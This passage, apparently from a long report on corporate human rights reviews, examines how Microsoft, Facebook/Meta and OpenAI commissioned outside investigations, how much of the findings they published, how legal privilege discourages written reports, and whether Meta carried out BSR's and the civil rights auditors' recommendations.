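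### The files nobody opened

Microsoft, Covington and the consultants worked from Microsoft's business records, which Smith described as including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They did not open any content the ministry had stored. Business records can show what a customer bought, how much it used, where the data was and what Microsoft's employees wrote about it. They are poor evidence of whose calls were recorded, or whether an officer listened to one before an airstrike. Covington could therefore support the allegation about storage far better than it could test the allegation about killing. In its June summary, Microsoft neither repeated nor withdrew its May 2025 statement that it had found no evidence of harm.

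Smith cited privacy, writing that Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation and that customers need to be able to rely on that. This is a serious concern, because hospitals, banks and governments keep confidential files on commercial clouds, and many would leave a provider that opened those files whenever a newspaper made an accusation. Opening the files in this case might also have meant strangers listening to Palestinians' private calls.

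But the privacy rule protected the customer accused of surveillance, and the people on the recordings had no say. If a provider can never look at customers' content, enforcing its ban on mass surveillance depends on account records, candid employees and leaks. Microsoft could have asked the ministry to let a neutral expert examine a sample, or written a right of inspection into its contracts for sensitive government work. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services complied with the terms, but it has not reported asking to inspect anything.

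An intelligence agency might well have refused, and the evidence may already have been gone. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) cites a Guardian report that the data appeared to have left the country after the August story.

Privacy cannot explain why the May review missed the storage in the Netherlands. Covington found evidence of it without opening a single customer file.

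### The customers and products left out

Privacy is also a poor reason to focus on one unit, because Microsoft has business records for all its customers. Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025) called for a comprehensive review of the company's business with the Israeli authorities, and Amnesty International wanted Microsoft to examine all its contracts in Israel.

In May 2026, five groups spelled out what such a review might include, in Access Now's *Joint letter to Microsoft regarding Israeli military use of Azure cloud*. They pointed to reports that Azure also served the army's central computing unit and an air force unit that manages databases of potential targets. They listed a system for managing the Palestinian population registry and an app Palestinians use to request permits for work or medical care, and cited an estimated 19,000 hours of engineering support to military intelligence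 units. Much of this comes from press reports and leaks, and it does not establish that each service contributed to abuse. But Microsoft could check many of the basic facts against its own contracts, invoices and support records. The groups asked it to publish the investigation's scope, including the entities and services under review.

The narrow scope also affected what Microsoft did next. When it disabled the services in September 2025, AP asked how it would stop the military from moving the surveillance to any of its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions. SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft would not answer. An Israeli security official told AP that the decision would not damage the military's operational capabilities. Nasr called the decision a significant win but noted that most of Microsoft's contract with the military remained in place.

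*Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict*, from the business and human rights think tank IHRB, called Microsoft's steps "extremely meaningful" and argued that the company's other business in Israel need not be affected unless it risks complicity in international crimes. That is a sensible limit on which services to withdraw, but Microsoft would have to examine its other contracts to know which carry that risk.

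### Causes and responsibility

Microsoft published almost nothing about causes. Its June summary does not explain how a military unit came to use Azure in this way, who at the company approved the work or why the May review missed it. Microsoft also did not classify its own role under the UN Guiding Principles. BSR's classification of Facebook was debatable, but it gave critics a specific position to challenge. The five groups had asked how Microsoft planned to provide a remedy to the Palestinians affected, and the summary does not answer that question.

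The company does seem to have investigated some of these matters. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had looked into whether its Israeli subsidiary was open with headquarters about the ministry's use of Microsoft's systems. The subsidiary's head and several other managers left. According to the Guardian, investigators also examined whether Israeli employees felt divided loyalties between Microsoft and the military. The Decoder, which relays both reports, criticised Microsoft for leaving the departures out of its summary. EFF had already complained that the public should not have to infer how the departure of the subsidiary's head was connected to the investigation.

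The responsibility of senior executives is just as unclear. The leaked documents described a 2021 meeting at which, according to +972 Magazine, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed the partnership with Unit 8200. Microsoft said he attended for only ten minutes and that claims of leadership support for the surveillance project were false. Covington may have resolved that dispute, but Microsoft has not published a finding on it.

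### The five follow-up areas

Microsoft announced five areas of follow-up, which combine Covington's suggestions with its own ideas without marking which are which.

| Area | What Microsoft is doing | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews before signing national security contracts | Revising the process to make human rights checks more effective | Very little, unless Microsoft publishes how many deals it reviewed, changed or refused |
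| Security clearances outside the United States | Examining how it manages them in certain countries, which it does not name, and clarifying the rules for employees | Almost nothing |
| Periodic reviews of acceptable use and national security policies | Reconsidering what should trigger extra checks, including in conflict zones | Changes to its public terms, but not how it applies them |
| Guidance for employees | Improving training on the policies and on when to raise a question | The training material, if employees describe it |
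| Ways for employees to raise concerns | Running a reporting channel called Trusted Technology Review, which accepts anonymous reports | That the channel exists, but not what happens to the reports |

The reporting channel is the easiest to verify, since Microsoft announced it to the whole company in autumn 2025 and any employee can look for it. Microsoft gave a timetable only for training on the channel, which is due in the financial year that began in July 2026. It plans to share progress in its annual human rights report, so outsiders will depend on the company's own account for most items on the list. Microsoft announced no change to its rule on customer content, and no right for an outside reviewer to inspect how a government uses its services.

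IHRB observed that journalism, not staff criticism, had triggered Microsoft's action. But the journalists' sources included Microsoft insiders, so a channel that employees trusted might have brought the facts to headquarters sooner. That trust may be hard to win, because more than a dozen employees were fired or arrested after protests over the military contracts. KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026) reported that organisers were still calling on Microsoft to cut its ties with the Israeli military in August 2026, a year after an encampment at the company's headquarters.

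## How much of the findings does the public see?

Facebook published BSR's Myanmar report in full, but the public knows what Covington found about the Israeli military only from Microsoft's statements. Companies have also released reviews in several other forms, which the table orders from most to least disclosure.

| What the company releases | Example | What outsiders still lack |
|---|---|---|
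| The full report | BSR on Facebook in Myanmar, 2018 | Interview notes and internal documents |
| A report open to redaction | METR and Redwood Research on OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Any non-public details OpenAI chose to remove |
| The reviewer's summary | BSR on Facebook in Cambodia, 2020 | Most of the evidence and reasoning |
| The company's summary | Meta on Foley Hoag's work in India, 2022 | The reviewer's own account of what it found |
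| Recommendations, with little else | Microsoft's follow-up to Covington's review, 2026 | The findings behind the recommendations |
| Nothing | Capital One's report on its 2019 data breach, which the bank tried to withhold even from people suing it | Everything |

The order is rough, because a detailed company summary could tell readers more than a report with little detail. But a reviewer that shortens its own report chooses which findings to keep. When the company shortens the report and readers see no criticism, they cannot tell whether the reviewer made none or the company left it out.

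### Sri Lanka, Indonesia and Cambodia

Facebook commissioned assessments of three more Asian countries in 2018. The consultancy Article One assessed Sri Lanka and Indonesia, and BSR assessed Cambodia. In May 2020, Facebook published the reviewer's executive summary and its own response for each country, as announced in *An Update on Facebook's Human Rights Work in Asia* (Sissons and Warofka, 2020).

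Sri Lanka suffered deadly violence in 2018. Article One's *Sri Lanka HRIA Executive Summary* says one purpose of the work was to determine how far Facebook's platform had contributed to harm, a question about the past that BSR had largely avoided in Myanmar. The assessment found that Facebook's lack of a serious response to signs of abuse may have helped to stoke the violence, according to the Daily Mirror's *Sri Lanka* (2020), which also reported that the company had apologised. So a summary can be enough to make a damaging finding public, although Sri Lankans waited about two years for this one.

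Facebook's responses were less informative in places. Facebook (2021) wrote that the Sri Lanka assessment, along with related work, had "helped change Facebook policies, operations, and products". It used the same sentence about Indonesia, so readers cannot tell from it what either assessment changed. Facebook also credited its services with "important, positive human rights impacts" in both countries.

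The Cambodia summary better shows what readers lose without the full report. BSR consulted around 35 people on one visit to the country and interviewed Facebook employees. As in Myanmar, Facebook paid and BSR kept editorial control. BSR found that Cambodians relied on Facebook for independent news in a country whose free press had been systematically dismantled. It also found that many users censored themselves and some had faced arrest for what they posted, liked or shared.

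BSR listed seven areas of human rights that Facebook affected, but for five of them it wrote only what the effects "may include", so readers cannot easily tell which effects had occurred and which were only possible. Facebook did not publish BSR's longer report, which contains further explanation and evidence. The summary also does not classify Facebook's responsibility under the UN Guiding Principles, so critics had no conclusion to challenge comparable to the disputed finding on Myanmar.

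The recommendations were disclosed much more fully. BSR's *A Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook In Cambodia* (2020) makes 22, all of which appear in the summary. Five apply to every country where Facebook operates. Some were politically awkward, including calls for Facebook to take a public position on Cambodia's social media laws and to consider refusing political advertising in some countries without free and fair elections. Outsiders could hold Facebook to these recommendations, but they had little basis for judging whether they were the right ones.

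They also received it late. BSR did most of its interviews in October and December 2018, so even the latest of these were about 17 months old at publication.

Facebook called the release of executive summaries "unusually transparent". That was fair compared with other companies, which BSR noted rarely disclosed the findings of such assessments. Article One's *Assessment of FaceBook's HR Impact in Sri Lanka* (2020) also applauded the decision. But Facebook had published the whole Myanmar report only 18 months earlier.

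### India

India was Facebook's largest market, with 340 million users. In late 2019 the company commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to assess its effect on human rights there, according to Access Now's *Meta Human Rights*. Foley Hoag interviewed about 40 academics, journalists and members of civil society groups. Many of those groups had long warned that hate speech on the platform was endangering minorities, especially Muslims.

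The public then waited more than two years. JURIST's *Civil society questions Facebook for delaying India human rights impact assessment report* (2022) cites a Wall Street Journal story that campaigners feared Facebook was narrowing the report by raising technical objections and demanding more data. The story did not establish what Facebook had done to the draft. WBCSD's *Facebook stalling report on human rights impact in India, allege whistleblowers* reports that more than 20 organisations and three former employees, including the whistleblowers Frances Haugen and Sophie Zhang, demanded the findings in January 2022.

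In July 2022, Meta devoted four pages of its first annual human rights report to India. It wrote that Foley Hoag had noted the potential for Meta's platforms to be "connected to salient human rights risks ...", as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta Platforms In India Found Exposed To Human Rights Risks*. Those risks included hatred that incites violence, discrimination, and violations of privacy and personal security.

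"Connected to" is not one of the UN Guiding Principles' three categories of company involvement in harm, so it leaves open whether Meta had contributed to any harm and might owe the victims a remedy. "Caused by third parties" puts the blame on others. Readers of the four pages cannot tell whether Foley Hoag or Meta chose these words.

Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that Meta had left out Foley Hoag's analysis, conclusions and recommendations and had not committed to any next steps. Its statement, reproduced in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Access Now calls on Meta to disclose India´s Human Rights Impact Assesment* (2022), also said that Meta had emphasised its disagreement with the findings, which, by this account, it had not let readers see.

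Amnesty International's *The Human Rights Report makes no mention of the root cause* (2022) called the decision to publish only a four-page summary unacceptable. It also objected that Meta's annual report did not cover the risks from the company's algorithms, an omission critics had also found in BSR's Myanmar assessment. The free expression group ARTICLE 19, in *Meta*, did not consider the four pages a summary of the assessment at all. The Internet Freedom Foundation's *Meta's 1st Annual Human Rights Report Wrongs Humans of India* contrasted the four pages with what the company had released about other countries.

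The groups wanted all of Foley Hoag's findings and recommendations. Human Rights Watch's *Meta and Hate Speech in India* (2022) reports that Meta told the organisation it had no plans to publish anything further.

Meta gave security as its reason. Access Now asked it to explain those concerns to Indian groups in more detail, but accepted that an assessment could reveal behaviour that exposed Meta's staff to legal liability or government targeting. This danger is real and could justify removing names, and perhaps whole passages about dealings with officials, but it is a weaker reason for withholding every recommendation. Facebook had published BSR's recommendations for Cambodia even though people there were being jailed over Facebook posts and some of the recommendations implicitly criticised the government.

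Meta and Microsoft both hired the law firm Foley Hoag but made different choices about how much to release. Microsoft published enough of the reasoning in the assessment of its government contracts for Open MIC to dispute it in detail. Meta's choice of a law firm over a consultancy was therefore not decisive either.

### WilmerHale and the removal of Sam Altman

In March 2024, OpenAI published its own summary of a review of a boardroom dispute rather than harm to users. Its board had fired Sam Altman as chief executive on November 17, 2023, and four days later OpenAI decided to rehire him. In December, a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to OpenAI, the lawyers reviewed more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews.

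The committee released a few paragraphs of findings. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the old board. It found that the directors had acted quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to answer their concerns. It also found that they had been within their rights to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

OpenAI did not describe that conduct. It reported WilmerHale's conclusion that the old board's public statement, which accused Altman of not being consistently candid with the directors, had accurately recounted their reasons. That conclusion does not settle whether the directors were right about Altman. WilmerHale also found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety. This finding about the directors' motives does not mean that the lawyers examined OpenAI's products and found them safe.

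Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) attributed the summary's conclusions directly to WilmerHale, although OpenAI's committee had released the summary. Company summaries often benefit from such attribution because readers remember the respected firm's name rather than who chose the wording.

The public accounts also leave it unclear whether WilmerHale wrote a full report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) stated that the lawyers had submitted one and OpenAI had not published it, but OpenAI's announcement mentions only several briefings and findings, not a written report.

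The review came up again in Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit mission. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, asked the judge to keep WilmerHale's findings from the jury. He argued that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary while limiting his ability to examine the review's scope or independence, according to PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm's OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026).

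The judge largely agreed to the restriction. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed OpenAI's witnesses to testify that the company had consulted lawyers about the dismissal, but not that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. The judge reasoned that if OpenAI invoked the investigation's scope or nature, the court would need a "mini-trial" about the investigation. She did not criticise WilmerHale's work. The order does not settle whether a written report exists.

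### How legal privilege works

Musk had also complained of "selective privilege disclosures", meaning that OpenAI was revealing the parts of its lawyers' work that helped it while keeping the rest confidential. Companies have a strong incentive to rely on privilege after an incident. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, explain how it works after a data breach in the United States:

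1. The company calls a law firm, often before anyone else. The law firm then brings in the technical investigators, usually under a contract that the company, the lawyers and the investigators all sign.
2. The contract states that the investigators are helping the lawyers to advise the company. This can bring their work under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to give or obtain legal advice. A related rule, work-product immunity, protects material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they reasonably expect a lawsuit.
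3. Customers sue and demand the investigators' report. If the company claims privilege, a judge has to decide whether the investigation mainly served a legal purpose or an ordinary business one. Judges consider who hired, supervised and paid the investigators, what they wrote and who received it.
4. The company can lose attorney-client privilege by showing the material to outsiders. Courts disagree about whether sharing it with a regulator has this effect, but publication plainly puts the protection at risk.

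Privilege does not cover the underlying facts. A company cannot hide a server log by sending it to a lawyer, but it may be able to withhold the investigator's explanation of what the log means.

The bank Capital One followed the usual procedure in 2019, after hackers stole the data of 100 million customers. It hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton the day after discovering the breach, and together they hired the security company Mandiant. Mandiant wrote a report with a timeline, an analysis of the defences that had failed and advice on fixing them. Debevoise received the report first, then shared it with the bank's lawyers, directors and some technical staff.

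In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to customers who were suing it. The court concluded that the report mainly served business purposes, because the bank had not shown that the report would have looked much different without the threat of a lawsuit. The court also noted that the bank had an agreement with Mandiant before the breach and had shared the report with technical and management employees. Sharing the report with people who could use it therefore helped weaken the bank's claim to privilege.

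Courts have rejected other claims of privilege since. Baker Donelson's *Privilege Under Fire* describes a case in which the law firm Clark Hill had to hand over a forensic report that it had shared widely. Legal 500's *Data Protection and Cybersecurity* notes that other rulings still protect such reports. Lawyers therefore cannot promise clients that a written report will stay confidential, and a client worried about disclosure in court is safest without one.

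### What happens to written reports

Schwarcz and colleagues found that many lawyers discourage written reports on breaches. Between 2020 and 2022 they conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with breaches. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One lawyer said that about three quarters of their investigations had produced written reports before the Capital One ruling, and that at most a quarter did now. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups".

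When investigators did write a report, lawyers usually helped shape it. One lawyer asked for no adjectives or adverbs. An investigator who later worked in insurance recalled spending two or three days arguing with lawyers who did not want him to call a server vulnerable.

Several lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations. One described a client who receives nine suggestions and carries out three. If hackers return by a route that one of the other six would have closed, the list becomes evidence of negligence.

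Lawyers also restricted communication during the investigation. Many required investigators to include them in any substantive discussion with the client, and most allowed only a small group of decision makers to take part. Some preferred to hire investigators who had never worked for the client, because judges were more likely to see their work as legal advice, but those investigators then had to learn the client's systems during an emergency.

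Forensic investigators thought the secrecy left companies less secure. Technical staff who wanted money for better defences had no document to show their managers, and advice could get garbled when lawyers passed it on. Several lawyers replied that spoken advice was enough, and some dismissed written recommendations as boilerplate or as advertising for further services, which investigators do have a commercial interest in selling. But some lawyers also doubted that companies could remember complicated technical advice without writing it down.

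For anyone comparing incidents, the most important finding is that several lawyers were more willing to request a report when the client had good defences, and less willing when the client had been careless or was likely to face a lawsuit. The written record therefore tends to make companies look better than they were, and it includes the fewest reports on the incidents others could learn most from.

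The study cannot establish how common these practices are, because Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed prominent specialists and people whom other interviewees recommended, and did not interview companies' in-house general counsels. And because they studied data breaches, where lawsuits are a familiar risk, the same pressure may be weaker in a human rights assessment. Still, lawyers often prefer spoken reports in other internal investigations too, so there is reason to ask whether a written report exists before asking a company to publish it.

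### The case for confidentiality

Companies and reviewers have some good reasons not to publish everything, and the most pressing is witness safety. Cambodian activists who talked to BSR lived under a government that arrested people for Facebook posts, and in a small community a distinctive remark can identify an unnamed speaker. BSR considered executive summaries a "good balance" between openness, safety and commercial confidentiality. Its own Myanmar report is a partial counterexample, because BSR withheld the interviewees' identities and Facebook published the report in full.

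Security details can also help attackers, for example by revealing a weakness the company has not yet fixed. This is a strong reason to delay or redact some technical passages. The reason becomes weaker once the company has fixed the weakness, and it seldom justifies hiding a general conclusion about why the safeguards failed.

Candour is harder to reconcile with publication. Employees may admit less if they expect their words to appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit, and reviewers may soften their judgements. Interviews by Schwarcz and colleagues support this concern. One investigator avoided commenting in writing even on an obviously weak password, because a court might later obtain the emails. If companies had to publish every report under the present rules, some would probably commission vaguer reports or none.

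Schwarcz and colleagues propose giving a company's investigation of a cyberattack its own legal protection, which it would keep even after the company shared the results with insurers or regulators. The company would no longer need to route the work through lawyers to keep it confidential. In exchange, it would have to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis, so that regulators and people suing it could still establish what had gone wrong. This could produce more candid reports, but it would help regulators and plaintiffs more than the general public, who might still never read them.

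There is less direct evidence for the fear that publication deters future reviews. Facebook released the full Myanmar report in 2018, executive summaries in 2020 and four pages about India in 2022. It might have published less because openness had hurt it, or because it had more to lose in India, its largest market. In 2020, BSR expected more companies to publish executive summaries, but five years later its best example for AI was still Google's.

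## Do companies carry out the recommendations?

Facebook's Cambodia summary gave readers little of the evidence but all 22 recommendations, so they could at least watch what the company did next. Companies tend to report such progress as a count of recommendations "implemented", a word that can cover very different things. Suppose a reviewer tells a social media company to hire more Arabic-speaking moderators. Five things may follow:

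1. The company accepts the recommendation.
2. It announces an action, such as a recruitment drive.
3. It completes the action, and the new moderators start work.
4. An outsider checks that they are there and doing the job.
5. The harm falls, because the company now deletes fewer innocent Arabic posts.

A company can stop after any of these steps. For Facebook in Myanmar and for Microsoft, outsiders have had to rely largely on the companies' own brief accounts. The record is much fuller for BSR's 2022 review of Meta's conduct in Israel and Palestine, because Meta answered every recommendation and then published three updates.

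### What BSR found in Israel and Palestine

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem led to rocket attacks by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, and Israeli airstrikes. Users complained that Facebook and Instagram were suppressing Palestinian posts. That September the Oversight Board, which Meta created to hear appeals over its content decisions, recommended that an independent body examine whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta is bound by the Board's rulings on individual posts but not by its wider recommendations, as Dawn explains. Meta commissioned BSR the same month, although it had begun planning a rapid review before the Board made its recommendation.

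BSR found that Meta wrongly removed posts or penalised accounts (over-enforcement) more often per user for Arabic speakers, and that it more often left up rule-breaking posts (under-enforcement) in Hebrew. BSR also found that Meta had wrongly removed some Israelis' posts and missed some incitement against Israelis.

Some of the causes were mundane. Meta had software to detect hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, and it had lost Hebrew-speaking staff and contractors in the preceding weeks. Arabic posts may have gone to reviewers who did not know the dialect. One contractor, copying terms from a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade, blocked #AlAqsa, a hashtag people were using for one of the holiest mosques in Islam.

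BSR found unintentional bias but no intentional bias. Meta banned praise for groups on its list of "dangerous organisations", which relied heavily on US terrorist designations, even for what a group did as a government. Palestinians were therefore more likely to break the rule, which carried steep penalties. BSR concluded that Meta appeared to have harmed Palestinians' freedom of expression, among other rights. It counted what Meta failed to do as well as what it did, a broader approach than it had taken to incitement in Myanmar.

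BSR did not publish error rates, because Meta's data was not reliable enough for formal disclosure. Nobody knew how many posts in each language broke the rules, either. Outsiders therefore had no baseline for measuring later improvement.

### Meta's answers, and how it counted them

Meta (2022) replied to the 21 recommendations when BSR's report came out in September 2022. The last column shows the status of each group of recommendations in the final update, which covers work up to June 2025.

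| Meta's first answer | Number | What BSR had asked for | Meta's final count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementing | 10 | Review the rules on glorifying violence, on praise for banned groups and on listing dead historical figures; assess software for Arabic dialects; continue work on Hebrew software; add two controls on blocked keywords; report government requests; check accuracy in Arabic; track errors during a crisis | 9 implemented, 1 in progress |
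| Implementing in part | 4 | Explain penalties to users in more detail; work out staffing for surges in Hebrew and Arabic; add staff to handle urgent reports from outside groups; state publicly how Meta reads US terrorism law | 3 implemented, 1 dropped |
| Assessing feasibility | 6 | Match penalties to the offence; tell users about limits on their accounts; publish guidance for moderators; route Arabic posts by dialect; measure hate speech by the group it targets; keep content that victims may need as evidence | 4 implemented, 2 dropped |
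| No further action | 1 | Fund public research on counterterrorism law and social media | Not done |

In its first update, Meta (2023) counted five recommendations as complete, ten as in progress and six as closed. A year later, Meta (2024) reported ten complete and five in progress. In December 2025, Meta (2025) said it had "fully implemented" 16, was still working on one and would take no further action on four.

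Meta's count of completed recommendations rose from ten to 16, but only two of the six additions were newly completed. Meta had already done the other four by September 2022 and had previously listed them as closed. A footnote discloses this change and describes the four as actions from before the review, so by Meta's own account the review did not cause them. Counting them is still fair as a measure of whether Meta does what BSR advised.

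"Fully implemented" also overstates what Meta did. Meta marks a recommendation complete after "full or partial implementation" of its own commitments, which were sometimes narrower than what BSR asked for. For example, BSR wanted more staff and resources for the channel trusted groups use to report urgent problems. Meta clarified the channel's purpose, improved its tools and claimed to have met "the spirit of the recommendation". BSR also asked Meta to state publicly how it understood its duties under US terrorism law. Meta marked that complete after consulting experts and briefing civil society groups, but it didn't point to any public statement.

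Meta made substantial changes in completing other recommendations. In January 2024 it announced that it was replacing its ban on "praise" with a narrower one on "glorification", and it has since allowed more political discussion of banned groups. In November 2024, more than two years after the report and 13 months into the next war, it launched a system that sends Arabic posts to moderators likely to understand the dialect. This addressed one of the causes BSR suspected for wrongful removals. Meta expects the system to reduce errors but did not publish error rates in the update, so the public record shows only that this recommendation reached the third of five stages.

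The four abandoned recommendations and the one still in progress would all have produced or released information: fuller explanations for users, the guidance moderators follow, figures on who hate speech targets, public research, and the number of government requests to remove posts that broke no law. Meta gave reasons, including other priorities, limited resources and the difficulty of logging requests that arrive in many formats. It had also made its messages to users more specific for 43 kinds of violation. Still, outsiders could have used much of the missing information to check the other 16 recommendations.

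### The next war

After a Hamas-led attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, began a much larger war, Human Rights Watch (2023) asked people around the world to report online censorship of any viewpoint on the conflict. For *Meta's Broken Promises*, researchers examined 1,285 reports and substantiated 1,050 cases of unjustified removal or suppression on Facebook and Instagram. All but one involved peaceful support for Palestinians. Human Rights Watch concluded that Meta had not kept its promises and that the problem had grown "more acute".

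The evidence does not fully support the second half of that conclusion. People volunteered these cases, and Human Rights Watch warns that they do not reflect the overall distribution of censorship, so they cannot show a trend. Meta had also completed only five of the outstanding recommendations by that summer and had set 2024 targets for several others, including the change to its rule on praise.

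But a collection of cases can show that a problem persists for at least some people after a company has acted on a recommendation. In September 2023, Meta marked as complete BSR's recommendation to tell users clearly when it limits their accounts. Within weeks, users told Human Rights Watch that they had lost features without warning, and in more than 300 cases they provided evidence that they could not appeal.

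Meta could also have made many of these mistakes even if it had carried out all 21 of BSR's recommendations. Most of the posts were in English, and Meta most often cited its spam policy as its reason for acting. BSR had concentrated on Arabic, Hebrew and the rules on violence and dangerous organisations, and none of its recommendations mentions spam.

The clearest broken promise is Meta's 2021 commitment to report on government requests. At the end of 2025, Meta still had no date for publishing the figures. According to media reports cited by Human Rights Watch, Israel's Cyber Unit sent social media companies 9,500 removal requests in the first weeks of the war, nearly 60% of them to Meta, and the companies complied with 94%.

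The October 2024 joint letter in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024) called Meta's action on BSR's findings insufficient. The signatories could criticize it in detail because BSR's report and Meta's updates were public, but they had no right to inspect Meta's systems.

### An auditor who reported more than once

Unlike the BSR review, Facebook's civil rights audit had an outsider who returned to check on progress. Civil rights groups and members of Congress pressed for the audit, which ran from May 2018 to July 2020. Laura Murphy, a veteran civil rights leader, led it with Megan Cacace of the law firm Relman Colfax. It covered only the United States and the main Facebook app. Facebook did not initially commit to publishing anything, but advocates pushed for it, and the auditors published reports in December 2018, June 2019 and July 2020.

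Murphy and Cacace (2020), in *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit*, compared what Facebook had promised in 2019 with what it had done. Facebook launched its promised policy against interference with the 2020 census in December 2019. In March 2020 the Trump campaign ran an advertisement that broke the policy, and Facebook took more than 24 hours to decide to remove it. The auditors reported the delay, Facebook's internal review of what had gone wrong, and later removals that suggested enforcement had improved. They also criticised Facebook for hiring voting and census experts later than planned, because it missed chances to use their advice. If Facebook had tracked its own progress, it would probably have marked both the policy and the hiring simply as complete.

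The auditors credited Facebook with several other changes:

- It widened its rules against voter suppression, at the auditors' urging, to cover false threats that voting could lead to arrest.
- It banned advertisements that told Americans not to vote.
- It stopped advertisers from targeting US housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or postcode.
- It created a vice president's post for civil rights.

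The auditors criticised Facebook for exempting politicians from fact-checking and for leaving up three posts by President Trump in May 2020 that they believed clearly broke its rules on violence and voting. They also wanted more work on algorithmic bias and on organised hatred of Muslims, Jews and other groups. Facebook had agreed to add civil rights questions to some product reviews, but all but one of those reviews were voluntary. The auditors feared that the company's recent decisions would obscure its progress.

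Independent reporting stopped when the audit ended, and after that Meta reported its own progress. Meta (2021) reported that it had implemented 65 of the 117 recommendations and actions. Engadget reported that another 42 were "in progress or ongoing". By March 2023, Meta (2023) reported that 97 had "either been implemented or represent ongoing work". The totals of 65 and 97 are not comparable because the second includes ongoing work, so readers cannot tell how much of the increase, if any, came from finished work.

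A company can also reverse changes it has already made. The auditors had praised Facebook for promoting its chief diversity officer and for promising to spend more with minority-owned suppliers. In January 2025 Meta abolished its diversity team, reassigned that officer and ended its efforts to recruit suppliers from underrepresented groups, according to Platformer's *Meta just killed its diversity, equity and inclusion program*. Axios (2025) reported that Roy Austin, who had built the civil rights team, was leaving the same week. Black Enterprise's *Legal Defense Fund Pulls Out Of Meta’s Civil Rights Advisory Group* reported that the NAACP Legal Defense Fund quit the group in April over the changes. No auditor was still publishing reports on the 117 items.

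### Wider numbers

Nobody seems to keep a record of how often technology companies carry out reviewers' recommendations. The closest long-running data measure whether companies respond to allegations at all. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Accusations and actions* covers more than 700 requests for technology companies to respond to allegations of human rights abuse between 2013 and 2023. Companies replied to 48% of them, and the rate fell from 57% in 2018 to 40% in 2023. Companies with a human rights policy replied more often. But a reply may be only a denial, so these figures do not measure even the first of the five stages.

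Meta's Oversight Board has a better record of getting its recommendations carried out. It issued more than 300 in five years, and Meta implemented 75% of them, according to *Meta Oversight Board Marks Five Years, Will Review Account Decisions in 2026* (2025). The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts full and partial implementation together and verifies them "through published information". This is an outside check, and the Board, unlike BSR, is permanent and can return to a subject. But published information mostly shows whether Meta changed a rule or feature, not whether users are better off.

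Meta and the Board sometimes try to measure the effects of the Board's recommendations. After a 2022 decision on protest in Iran, Instagram posts containing one slogan against the country's supreme leader rose by 29%. This suggests people could speak more freely, although events in Iran could also have increased use of the slogan. Meta's *Tracking the Oversight Board's Impact* listed only 12 such assessments in October 2025, most based on internal data. By that December, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations (Turner, 2026, *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*).

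### Easy recommendations

A high completion rate may also mean that the reviewer asked for little. Hospitals have studied this problem longer than technology companies have. Hospitals investigate serious errors and recommend changes, which researchers can grade by how likely they are to work. Strong recommendations are for changes to equipment or processes that make the error hard to repeat. Extra staff or better software usually rank as medium. Training and new written policies rank as weak because they rely on busy people remembering them. Hibbert and colleagues (2018), in *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?*, graded 1,137 recommendations from public hospitals in Victoria, Australia, and found that 8% were strong, 44% medium and 48% weak.

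The scale does not fit social media well, because a written rule there also determines what software deletes. But many of BSR's 21 recommendations are undemanding. Five begin with "review" or "assess", and a company can satisfy most of those by studying a question without changing anything. Three more begin with "continue". Meta counted 16 recommendations as implemented, and seven of those are among these eight.

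BSR had reasons to word these recommendations cautiously. For example, it could not be sure that software for Arabic dialects was feasible. Meta's review of its rule on praise also did lead to a new rule. But a count of completed recommendations treats a finished study the same as a working system.

### Is partial adoption better than none?

Companies can reasonably reply that carrying out 16 of 21 recommendations is better than carrying out none, and for some of the 16 this is plainly right. Meta now requires its own specialists to approve new blocked keywords, and as of September 2023 it knew of no repeat of the #AlAqsa mistake. Palestinian users benefit from that change even if Meta never funds research on terrorism law.

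The defence is weaker when the recommendations a company has not carried out are the ones that would show whether the others work. For example, without figures on hate speech by target, neither Meta nor its critics can tell whether antisemitic or anti-Palestinian posts have become rarer. The defence also fails if other decisions cancel the gains. In October 2023 Meta temporarily lowered the threshold at which it acted against possible violations, which Human Rights Watch argued would lead it to act against more posts that broke no rules.

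Partial adoption can also reduce the pressure to do the rest. Meta called its 2025 update final and moved the one unfinished item into its reports on the Oversight Board. In *Meta Takes Steps on Civil Rights, More Work Is Needed* (2021), the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, sensibly praised the company for examining itself in the earlier audit and kept asking for the remaining work, since "an audit alone does not fix problems".

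### Would the company have done it anyway?

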